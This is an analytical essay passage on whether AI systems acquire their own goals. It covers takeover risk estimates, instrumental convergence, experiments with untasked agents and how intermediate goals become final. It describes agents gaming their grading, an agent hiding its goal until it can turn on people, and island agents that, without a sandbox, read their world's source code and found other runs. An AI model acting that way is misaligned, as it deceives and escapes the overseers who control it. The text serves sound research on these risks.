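According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

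Constantin (2026) also reports a nearer-term estimate from Christiano in the article *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The two estimates are compatible because a system able to take over might not do so.

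Christiano is worried about training. He thinks that it rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Thorstad cites an early example in which an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Christiano told Patel that better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but he doubted that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

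These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and other experts would give very different ones. But Christiano knows the training methods unusually well, and his concern doesn't depend on machines developing human-like ambitions. His definition of takeover doesn't specify where the goals come from, so it would include systems following a person's careless instruction, provided nobody could stop them.

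### Would a capable system keep its final goal?

People who expect AI systems to have dangerous goals disagree about whether those goals would last. Bostrom expects a capable agent to protect its final goal, because keeping the goal makes the agent more likely to achieve it. For software that can copy itself or move between computers, he thinks keeping the goal matters more than the survival of any one copy. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that needed others to trust it. That agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect its code to confirm this. An agent might also drop a part of its goal that took up a lot of memory and was unlikely ever to matter.

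The usual argument that a rational agent will never change its final goal is what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the "finality argument". The agent judges every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a published comment on Totschnig's paper, says the argument requires an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function.

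Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI system with a general understanding of the world might well revise its final goal. His first reason is that what a goal means depends on what the agent believes. He borrows the question of whether an agent meant to maximise paperclips would still be making paperclips, rather than bits of wire, once it had used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. If the agent decides it wouldn't be, it will have to stop well before converting the universe. Precise technical language doesn't fully solve the problem, since technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An instruction that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning released, would puzzle anyone who received it today.

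An agent that can reinterpret its goal is a problem for anyone who hopes to write down a goal once and rely on it forever. But an agent that reinterprets "paperclip" is still trying to make paperclips, so it is debatable whether it has chosen a new goal. Totschnig thinks it has for practical purposes, because nobody could predict where the reinterpretation would lead.

Totschnig's other reason is that a general AI would understand that goals need some justification, such as a value they serve, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. It might therefore reject making endless paperclips as pointless. Bostrom's paper contains a possible reply, which draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. An agent could believe that nothing justifies making paperclips and still be motivated to make them, just as a smoker can think smoking is a bad idea and still light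 another cigarette. Totschnig would need to show that any intelligent agent would be less motivated to pursue a goal it recognised as unjustified, but he seems to assume this.

If Totschnig is right, people needn't fear an unstoppable paperclip maker, but they also can't count on a superintelligence to keep serving them. On Bostrom's view, a superintelligence would keep its goal whether that goal was chosen well or badly.

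### The timing problem

Totschnig thinks a rational agent might have good reasons to change its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent doesn't need a good reason to do so. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which they say doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

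In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Declining isn't irrational, because she no longer has the goal. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, so she hadn't failed to act on the goal then either. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

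The obvious objection is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* developed this objection with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that she fails only after she has lost the goal. The commenter answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and Marian fails to do that while she still has the goal.

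The commenter's answer is convincing for agents that judge the future by their present goals. Another participant expressed this condition in symbols. Let $V_t(s)$ be the value that the agent's goal at time $t$ gives to a state $s$, and let $t_0$ be the present. An agent that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$$

judges every future state by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$ judges each state by whatever goal it will have at the time. It would want to give itself a very easy goal immediately, if it could. So whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future, and being good at choosing means doesn't settle that.

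Southan conceded in the thread that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The paper claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. This matters for proofs about every possible superintelligence, but it offers little reassurance about systems that developers build to pursue long-term outcomes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also provides some support for Bostrom. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are random. The timing problem concerns only goal preservation, so the pi agent would still have reasons to keep running and get more computers.

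### Fourie's alternative

In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Willem Fourie (2025) accepts that capable systems will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but he doesn't think this gives them ends of their own. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment.

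He explains intermediate goals with what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning what is required to achieve a certain end. Building a house, for example, requires materials such as bricks and beams. Likewise, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources even though no designer asked it to. Other behaviour arises by accident, when training, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure combine in a way nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such a coincidence is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

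Fourie concludes that people should manage intermediate goals rather than expect to eliminate them the way they would fix software bugs. For example, developers could make a system plan over shorter periods, which would reduce its need to acquire resources or preserve itself.

This is a useful middle position, because it lets someone agree with Drexler that people supply the ends and still expect much of the behaviour that worries Bostrom. But "necessity" is often too strong a word, since most tasks don't require an agent to resist being switched off in the way that a house requires materials, even if resisting would slightly improve the agent's chances of success. Fourie's account also doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because designers would have "imposed" an accidental final goal only in the weak sense of having caused it.

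### What the view predicts as capability rises

If instrumental convergence is right, agents that plan better should more often take steps their tasks don't require, such as getting extra access or avoiding interruption. These steps should be similar across different tasks, and most common when the task is long and the steps carry no penalty. They should be less common when the task has a clear end, or when agents know they will be switched off only after finishing it.

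The argument from training implies that a larger model trained only to predict text should not become more power-seeking, however capable it was, but that a smaller one with extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks might. Researchers could therefore mistake an effect of training for an effect of capability, because developers have tended to increase both together.

Bostrom expects more capable agents to be generally better at keeping their final goals and more inclined to do so. Totschnig instead expects an agent to become more likely to reinterpret or reject its goal as it learns more about the world.

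These predictions are hard to test because a capable agent might have reasons to hide its goals. Bostrom imagined a system that cooperates with people as long as doing so helps it calculate digits of pi, and turns on them once it expects to calculate more digits without them. Until then, it would behave just like a system that was content to serve.

The same difficulty affects runs in which a system is given no task. Instrumental convergence applies only to an agent that already has a final goal, so an agent without one would have no reason to gather resources or keep itself running. If training has given an agent a lasting final goal, it should pursue that goal when it has no task. But if it knew that researchers were watching and might retrain it, it could instead do something harmless until they gave it a task.

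## What current agents do when they are given no task

Several groups of researchers have run agents without giving them a task, and the results vary widely. Some agents spent thirty hours building, climbing and playing invented games, while others read the files available to them and then did nothing. These runs are evidence about whether AI systems can get goals from any source other than people, but they have little bearing on whether people should allow it.

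### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put thirteen copies of an agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest a column called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent could type commands to walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Its only view of the island was a text list of where everything was. The island had no score and nothing to win.

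Every hour, the harness restored the island to its starting state, removing anything the agent had built, and began a new session with the model. The agent kept only a folder containing two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs it had written.

The runs started identically and soon diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built columns at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, bowled with the rock, threw the ring into the sea, and then built a heart as a "memorial" to it. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, checking a list of its earlier figures to avoid repeats. The figures included a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat.

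Agent 12's specialty came partly from a mistake. It had written in its memory file that jumping was useless for climbing and labelled this "verified". It never got onto a platform, while the other twelve agents worked out how to climb by jumping.

Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour has the outward features of play, such as self-imposed rules and goals the agent isn't strongly committed to. In one episode, agent 10 recorded fifty cycles of juggling two blocks in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent must have been grabbing each block again before it moved away. The agent noticed this, cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules, completing ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

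Nobody had asked for juggling, and the agent had no evident further use for an honest record. This looks like a final goal, pursued for its own sake. However, Cloos and colleagues describe only the agent's behaviour, not what inside the model produced it. A habit of checking its own work, which is useful in a coding agent, could produce the same behaviour.

### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent a fresh copy of the island, one hour and an assigned goal. They compared the results with those of thirteen new agents that used the same model and harness but had blank memory files.

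One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Twelve cubes are enough for only two, so building a third required knowing that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers. When the goal was to get objects onto the Spire, experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and newcomers 3.5. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, though two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

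The model's weights never changed, so anything the agents had learned had to be in their files. The researchers confirmed this by editing the files. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from agent 2's memory, the agent went from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other goals stayed the same. Agent 7's memory contained the false belief that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and deleting this belief improved its tower.

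Six agents also discovered something the researchers hadn't known about their own simulator, which is that a block thrown during a jump keeps some of the jump's speed. In the island's code, an object's velocity when thrown is

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the throwing speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ is the direction, $\hat y$ points straight up and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ is the agent's own velocity. An OpenAI model had added the last term while writing the code, without anyone requesting it. Agent 1 had measured a peak height of 19.55 for a throw from standing. A throw on the way up in a jump reached 32.24. The agent guessed the reason and predicted that a throw on the way down would do worse than one from standing, and it reached only 16.27.

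Untasked activity can therefore be useful, which gives developers a reason to allow it. It can also happen during assigned work. One newcomer in the tower test built two towers, noted that this was the maximum possible with twelve blocks, and went off to explore. While moving the rock, it found a cube that hadn't been there before. It worked out where the cube had come from, went back to building, and finished with five towers.

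### How much came from the prompt and the harness

The study's replay site, also titled *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal". The disposition came from a file stating that the agent was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. Another instruction called it "a being living in your world". The name Eko, which agent 9 spelled out, also came from its prompt.

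The agents also relied heavily on the harness to keep going. It opened each session with the word "Begin". The model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even so, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, which is partly why Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets. They expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks.

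To test how much the description of a curious character mattered, the researchers ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file containing it. They also cut their additions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) to little more than the locations of the agent's folder and the island's controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This is good evidence that the agents weren't simply acting out the character in the file. But five runs could easily miss a moderate difference, and the researchers classified activities using a list they had made from the main runs. The shorter prompt also left other encouragement in place. The harness still prompted the agents to continue. The memory file still had a template with instructions to label beliefs as verified or as hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which is close to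 suggesting that the agents run experiments.

Other models behaved differently even with the curiosity file. The researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. An AI judge that searched the records for episodes of play found about 38 per agent in the thirteen Opus runs, 15 in the five GPT-5.5 runs and 22 in the five Kimi runs.

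The curiosity file made little visible difference to Opus and did not make the other models behave like Opus, which suggests that the model matters more than the file. But the researchers changed the coding assistant along with the model, so some of the difference between models could be due to the assistant.

One GPT-5.5 agent behaved more like a caretaker than a player. In its first hour, it set out blocks to mark the compass directions. Each reset returned the blocks to their original pile, so for twenty-nine consecutive sessions the agent carried four of them out again, walking about 400 metres each time. Only checking programs that the agent had written used the markers. The agent resembles the maid in Covrigaru and Lindsay's example, who has to keep clean dishes in the cabinets, but the maid's task came from a butler, while nobody told the agent to maintain the markers.

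The agent was not very strict about the goal, however. When a block settled in slightly the wrong place, the agent often recorded the new position as the correct one, writing that "validation should reflect reality, not nostalgia". Over many sessions the markers drifted outwards until some fell off the island, and the agent gave their roles to other blocks. Someone who accepted Bostrom's argument that capable agents will protect their final goals would not expect an agent to redefine its goal so easily.

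The agent's notes also explain much of its persistence. It began each session with no memory of the last except what was in its files, which listed the markers and where they belonged. By the tenth session, those notes worked much like a task someone had left for it, although the agent had written them itself in an earlier session.

### Other untasked runs

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without giving them a world to explore. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the harness called the model again and passed on a note the model had written to itself. The model could save memories and message a human operator, but could not otherwise affect anything. Its prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also told it that it had to choose what to explore, which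 is rather like a task.

In seven of the eighteen runs, the agent took on a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3, for example, designed a search algorithm based on ant trails and wrote code for it that it had no way to run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One of these agents, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

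What the agents did depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Since every model received the same prompt, the prompt alone can't explain these differences. Szeider thinks they probably reflect training.

Three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, at or near zero, so some agreement between runs is unsurprising. Grok 4 varied even at zero, however. The operator also had some influence. One Gemini agent asked about its purpose and learned that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate. After the operator mentioned being mortal, one Opus agent concluded that being finite gives life meaning.

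The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* ran on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and its harness explicitly instructed it to propose a task whenever the user had not provided one. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common programming exercises. It sometimes proposed a task it had already done because it had not recorded doing it. It also tended to reread the same files in a loop. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so these examples can't show how common each behaviour was.

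Agents were much less active in workplace settings. *Read and Ignore* (2026) covers ten models in public-service scenarios, where the agents had access to relevant records but no specific task. The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but they produced something or took up a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent and were idle in 80.3 per cent. They stated that they needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of the runs, compared with 1.2 per cent in a sandbox without a workplace context.

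That last comparison may help explain why the agents were so active in the island runs. An office full of records suggests that somebody is in charge and will say what they want, while an island with a ring and some blocks suggests that the agents can play with them. Pointing the agents to particular files without setting a task hardly changed the results. Giving them an explicit task raised the share of runs that produced something to 86 per cent, but the agents read the records in only half of the runs with a task.

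Agents can also keep going because they are in the middle of something. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks. The agents still had their action history and the list of available actions. Removing the task description did not reliably stop them, and in some responses they acknowledged that the task was missing and carried on anyway. Activity without a task therefore does not always show that an agent has found a goal of its own.

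*OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran for long periods and talked to people and one another on the chat service Discord. At first, nearly everything they did was a reaction to a message, and they still started little on their own as more agents joined. The developers blamed this partly on machinery inadequate for sustained, self-directed work, which they then changed. What the agents wrote unprompted did become more distinct from one agent to another over time.

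### Agents designed to set their own goals

One way to build an autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, is to reward learning progress. For example, if the agent succeeded at goal $g$ a fraction $r_g(t-k)$ of the time in an earlier period and succeeds a fraction $r_g(t)$ of the time now, its progress is

$$LP_g = r_g(t) - r_g(t-k).$$

An agent that picks the goals on which it is making the most progress will ignore those it has mastered and those on which it is making no progress. Cloos and colleagues point out that their agents had no such human-written rule scoring their activities on the island.

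Some developers now ask language models to suggest interesting goals, assuming that the models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tests this assumption by comparing 175 people with five models, each run fifty times. In an alchemy game, players chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe by adding ingredients in the right order. After 144 free choices, they took a surprise test on all the potions.

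The researchers measured how varied the choices were using entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of choices that went to potion $i$. Entropy is zero for a player who always chooses the same potion, and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for one who chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.51, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.12.

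GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and kept making it. It was right in 87 per cent of its free choices but only 22 per cent of the test, while people were right in 40 per cent and 64 per cent respectively. Claude succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, yet it chose the same potion again 93 per cent of the time, and its most frequent choice was always the first potion on the list. Its success rate rose to 45 per cent when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and left the structure of the game unchanged.

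In a second game, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal and could switch to another kind when better offers appeared. People tended to switch too late. Claude switched in only ten of its forty runs, and only once in each of those. Its behaviour in the potion game suggests that it persisted because it failed to adjust, so persistence alone does not show that an agent has a final goal.

These models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A newer model, GPT-5.4, used the same web interface as people and still repeated its previous choice 84 per cent of the time. The experiment also differs from the island because people wrote the list of possible goals, so the models could not invent their own.

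### What was external in these runs

A goal can be external in where it comes from, what triggers the activity, or who controls it. The trigger was external in all of these runs. The island agents needed "Begin" and repeated messages telling them to continue, and Szeider's harness called its models again after every response. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) started an overnight session when the software detected that the user had been away for more than thirty minutes. Nobody told it what to do next, so it chose jobs using built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

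Control was also external, although nobody intervened during the island runs. The researchers could stop an agent or rewrite its memory, and they confined it to a sandbox where it could access only its folder and the island. In early runs without the sandbox, agents read the source code of their world, and some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Some also worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment.

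The origin of the goals is harder to determine. No instruction mentioned bowling, juggling or compass markers, so the agents generated these goals themselves. These were also top-level goals, unlike a coding agent's goal of finding the right file. But people chose the objects on the island and wrote the prompts, and the model learned about bowling from people. The agents contributed the particular choice of activity, which then influenced their later choices through their notes.

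### What each view can claim

Most of these results fit the view that AI systems will keep getting their goals from people. The agents needed something to keep calling them, their activities differed by model in ways that training could explain, and many agents in an office setting waited for instructions. After thirty hours of choosing their own activities, the experienced island agents also still took up assigned goals, and they outperformed newcomers on most of them.

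These people cannot claim that every goal traces back to an instruction, because the compass markers and the activities of the agents that ran without the curiosity file do not. They can still say that the goals came from people through training and human writing, but this is the weaker version of their view.

Those who expect capable systems to acquire their own goals can point out that agents already invent goals nobody specified, pursue them for hours and return to them after a reset. There is much less support for instrumental convergence in Szeider's eighteen runs, where no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. The agents could only save notes and message the operator, so they could not have taken much, but they could have used those messages to ask for more.

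The agents' projects were small, though, and an agent doesn't need more computers to make a sailboat out of twelve cubes. The runs therefore count against the idea that any agent left alone will start seeking power, but few proponents of instrumental convergence hold that idea. The runs don't show what an agent with a large, lasting goal would do.

### An experiment that could decide between them

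A better test would check whether the agent keeps the same goal when everything around it changes. Researchers could run many copies of one model in several unrelated worlds and harnesses, with plainly worded prompts and no template for the agent's notes. They could also let the agent end the run at any time instead of telling it to continue.

Once an agent had settled on a project, the researchers could delete every mention of it from the agent's files, as Cloos and colleagues did with techniques. They could also give one agent's notes to another. If a GPT-5.5 agent stopped carrying markers when it lost its notes, and a second agent started carrying them when it received those notes, the goal was in the notes. If the first agent went back to placing markers without its notes in many runs, the goal more likely came from the model's weights.

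The researchers could then assign the agent other work and limit its number of actions, so that continuing the project would leave fewer actions for the assignment. An agent whose goals come from people should drop its project, while a capable agent with a final goal of its own should leave some of the assigned work undone to pursue that goal. Repeating the experiment with copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether that training had produced the goal.

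A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because an agent that recognised the experiment might hide its goal. Developers could partly avoid this problem by examining what agents do in ordinary use when they finish a job early and nobody has told them to stop.

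## How an intermediate goal can come to act as a final one

Agents running without a task have invented small goals for themselves, such as carrying blocks around to mark the compass directions. An agent with a task could acquire a final goal differently, by starting to pursue one of its intermediate goals for its own sake. People do this fairly often. Someone might take up running to lose weight and still be running years after losing it. If AI systems can do the same, they could end up with final goals that nobody gave them, even if every job starts with a person's request. That would count against the claim that AI systems can get their goals only from people.

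This is different from instrumental convergence, in which staying in operation or gaining resources remains a means to whatever the agent ultimately wants.

### What would count

Suppose a coding agent has to fix some failing tests, and it tries to get access to a company server because the tests run only there. Access is an intermediate goal. It would be acting as a final goal if the agent kept pursuing it in any of these situations:

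- The agent believes that access no longer helps the task. For example, it has found that the tests also run on the programmer's laptop, but it keeps applying for access anyway.
- Pursuing access costs the task. The agent can take only a limited number of actions, and it knowingly spends so many on the server that the tests stay broken.
- Someone has withdrawn the task. The programmer cancels the job, and the agent goes on trying to get into the server.

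People usually drop an intermediate goal once they know it has stopped being useful. As Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, they don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. Someone who makes the trip without knowing the chocolate has sold out is mistaken, but isn't treating the trip as a final goal. The same is true of an agent that wrongly thinks the tests need the server.

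It can be hard to tell a goal from a mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model navigate mazes, some of which contained a key but no door. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers treat the key as a distraction, which seems right, because nothing suggests that the agent knew the key was useless and wanted it anyway.

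Behaviour after a cancelled task is ambiguous too. An agent might keep its access to the server because it expects similar work tomorrow, or out of habit. Finding a new way into the server when the old one stops working is better evidence of a goal than sending the same request fifty times.

An AI system could adopt an intermediate goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this "intrinsification" in *Technical Report*, a study of agents that drift from their assigned goals. Intrinsification could happen in at least three ways: through training, through an agent's records of its own work, and through reflection on its goals.

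### Training that rewards the means

People's choices reflect both what they want for its own sake and what they think will help them get it, and a reward function based on those choices can mix up the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces this problem with the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

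An example with only three states illustrates how much damage a slight mix-up between intermediate and final goals can do. The common state gives a reward of 0. The middle state represents an intermediate goal and gives −1, because getting things done takes effort. The last state represents the final goal and gives a large reward, $M$. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the middle state. There it can stay or move on to the last state, which always leads back to the common state. The person wants the agent to maximize its average reward per step over the long run.

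Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one in the last. Each cycle takes about 102 steps and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, so the average is

$$\frac{19}{102} \approx 0.19$$

per step. This is the best that any agent can do. The worst is to reach the middle state and stay there forever, for an average of −1.

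Now suppose that developers train the agent on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. The proxy is correct except that it gives the middle state a reward of $x$ instead of −1. An agent that stays there earns $x$ per step according to the proxy, and one that keeps cycling earns $(x + 20)/102$. Staying is better whenever

$$x > \frac{20}{101} \approx 0.198.$$

A proxy reward of just over 0.2 for the intermediate goal, a hundredth of the reward for the final goal, makes the worst behaviour look best. The agent can collect this small reward at every step but can reach the final goal only about once in 102 steps.

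A proxy could be wrong in many ways, so Marklund and colleagues define the particular error they have in mind. The value of a state, $V_*$, measures how well an agent will do in the long run if it starts there and acts optimally. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because the last state comes next. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

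for some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. Here $r$ is the true reward, and $c > 0$ and $k$ are constants that change the scale but not which behaviour scores best. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. In the example, with values measured relative to the common state, a 7 per cent conflation gives these figures:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward ($\beta = 0.07$) |
|---|---|---|---|
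| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Last | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |

The proxy almost exactly matches the final goal, but an agent that maximises it will never leave the middle state. The smallest conflation that has this effect here is about 6.1 per cent.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. However small the minimum degree of conflation, if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. Making the proxy more accurate therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless the conflation disappears entirely or the final goal is less valuable or easier to reach.

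### How a reward function picks up the error

Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it gets a reward only at the end. One team rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, and the agent learned to circle the destination without arriving. Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy for such cases in 1999. Developers can reward the agent for making progress and take the reward back when it loses that progress, so that going in circles earns nothing. In the three-state example, the agent would get a bonus for entering the middle state but nothing extra for staying there.

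The error is harder to avoid when an algorithm learns the reward function from people's choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm is built on the assumption that the person prefers the clip containing more reward. But people might prefer a clip in which the agent reaches the middle state because they know what usually follows. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by future value, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, then with enough data the algorithm learns the value function itself, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$). The agent in the example then gets stuck if the final goal is worth even slightly more than 1.

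Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The agent kept receiving reward on the top rung, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for gradually longer. If the AI therapist's proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but another intermediate goal might then replace the first.

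Their oddest example concerns being switched off. Suppose the person ultimately wants the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are then useful, so a proxy with this error rewards them, and the agent may stay on to keep taking them. According to Bostrom's argument, an agent will protect itself as a means to its final goal, but here it would stay on because of a mistake about somebody else's goal.

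In all these cases, the intermediate goal was a person's. The theorem is about a human goal being misread in training, not about an agent inventing one. The agent in the middle state was never staying there as a means to another goal.

The theorem also covers only the three-state example, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely reach the rewarding states but can easily stay in useful ones. They concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem assumes that the agent perfectly maximises its long-run average reward. With a fixed deadline, an agent in the middle state would score best by waiting there and moving on at the last moment, so it would finish the task late rather than never. Real coding tasks usually have an end, so they are less vulnerable than a job such as running a business for years.

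### Motives that did well in training

Redwood Research gives an argument that training could also turn one of an agent's own intermediate goals into a final one. The argument is part of its account of fitness-seeking motives, such as wanting a high score. For the developers, a score is only a means to getting a useful model.

A model might seek high scores only because they help it achieve some long-term aim. Its reasoning must then include a condition, such as "seek high scores as long as this serves the aim". During training, seeking high scores always serves the aim, so the condition never changes what the model does. Redwood Research suggests that the model might then lose this unused reasoning, if it ever developed, and want high scores for their own sake, which would turn the intermediate goal into a final one.

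The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a similar process "value concretization" in *Value systematization*. Suppose an AI system wants to acquire resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, the broader goal might disappear.

Both arguments depend on the idea that training favours simple motives, but nobody knows how strongly it does or what counts as simple inside a large model. Ngo thinks the same process could make models safer. If a model behaved well only to further some hidden aim, and that aim rarely affected its actions, training might remove the aim and leave good behaviour as the model's final goal. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seeking will arise.

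People would see different signs depending on the kind of fitness-seeking. A model that wanted a high score on its current task might undermine the task by cheating, but it would have little reason to continue after someone cancelled the task and its scoring. A model that wanted to be deployed would still have a reason to continue. Redwood Research worries that developers who notice score-seeking and train against it might select for the desire to be deployed, which is harder to spot because such a model would give up reward to avoid looking bad.

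### Derived goals that outlive their reasons

While an agent is running, an intermediate goal might also become independent of the goal it was meant to serve, without any change to the model. The computer scientist Pei Wang explains how in *The self-organization of goals*, a chapter about intelligent systems, particularly his own reasoning system, NARS.

Wang divides goals into original ones, which someone gives the system, and derivative ones, which the system produces from them. Suppose NARS has a goal A and believes that achieving B would lead to A, at least to some extent. It then raises B's "desire-value", a number that combines the reasons for and against B from all the goals it has considered so far. NARS actively pursues B as a goal only if this number becomes high enough, because B might conflict with something more important.

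From then on, NARS processes B independently of A. In an ordinary program, a subroutine runs as part of the routine that called it and ends when that routine does. But a derivative goal like B can survive after NARS has achieved A or given up on it. Pursuing B can even make A impossible, because the belief that connected them only summarized past experience and may have been wrong. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and compares its beginnings to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937.

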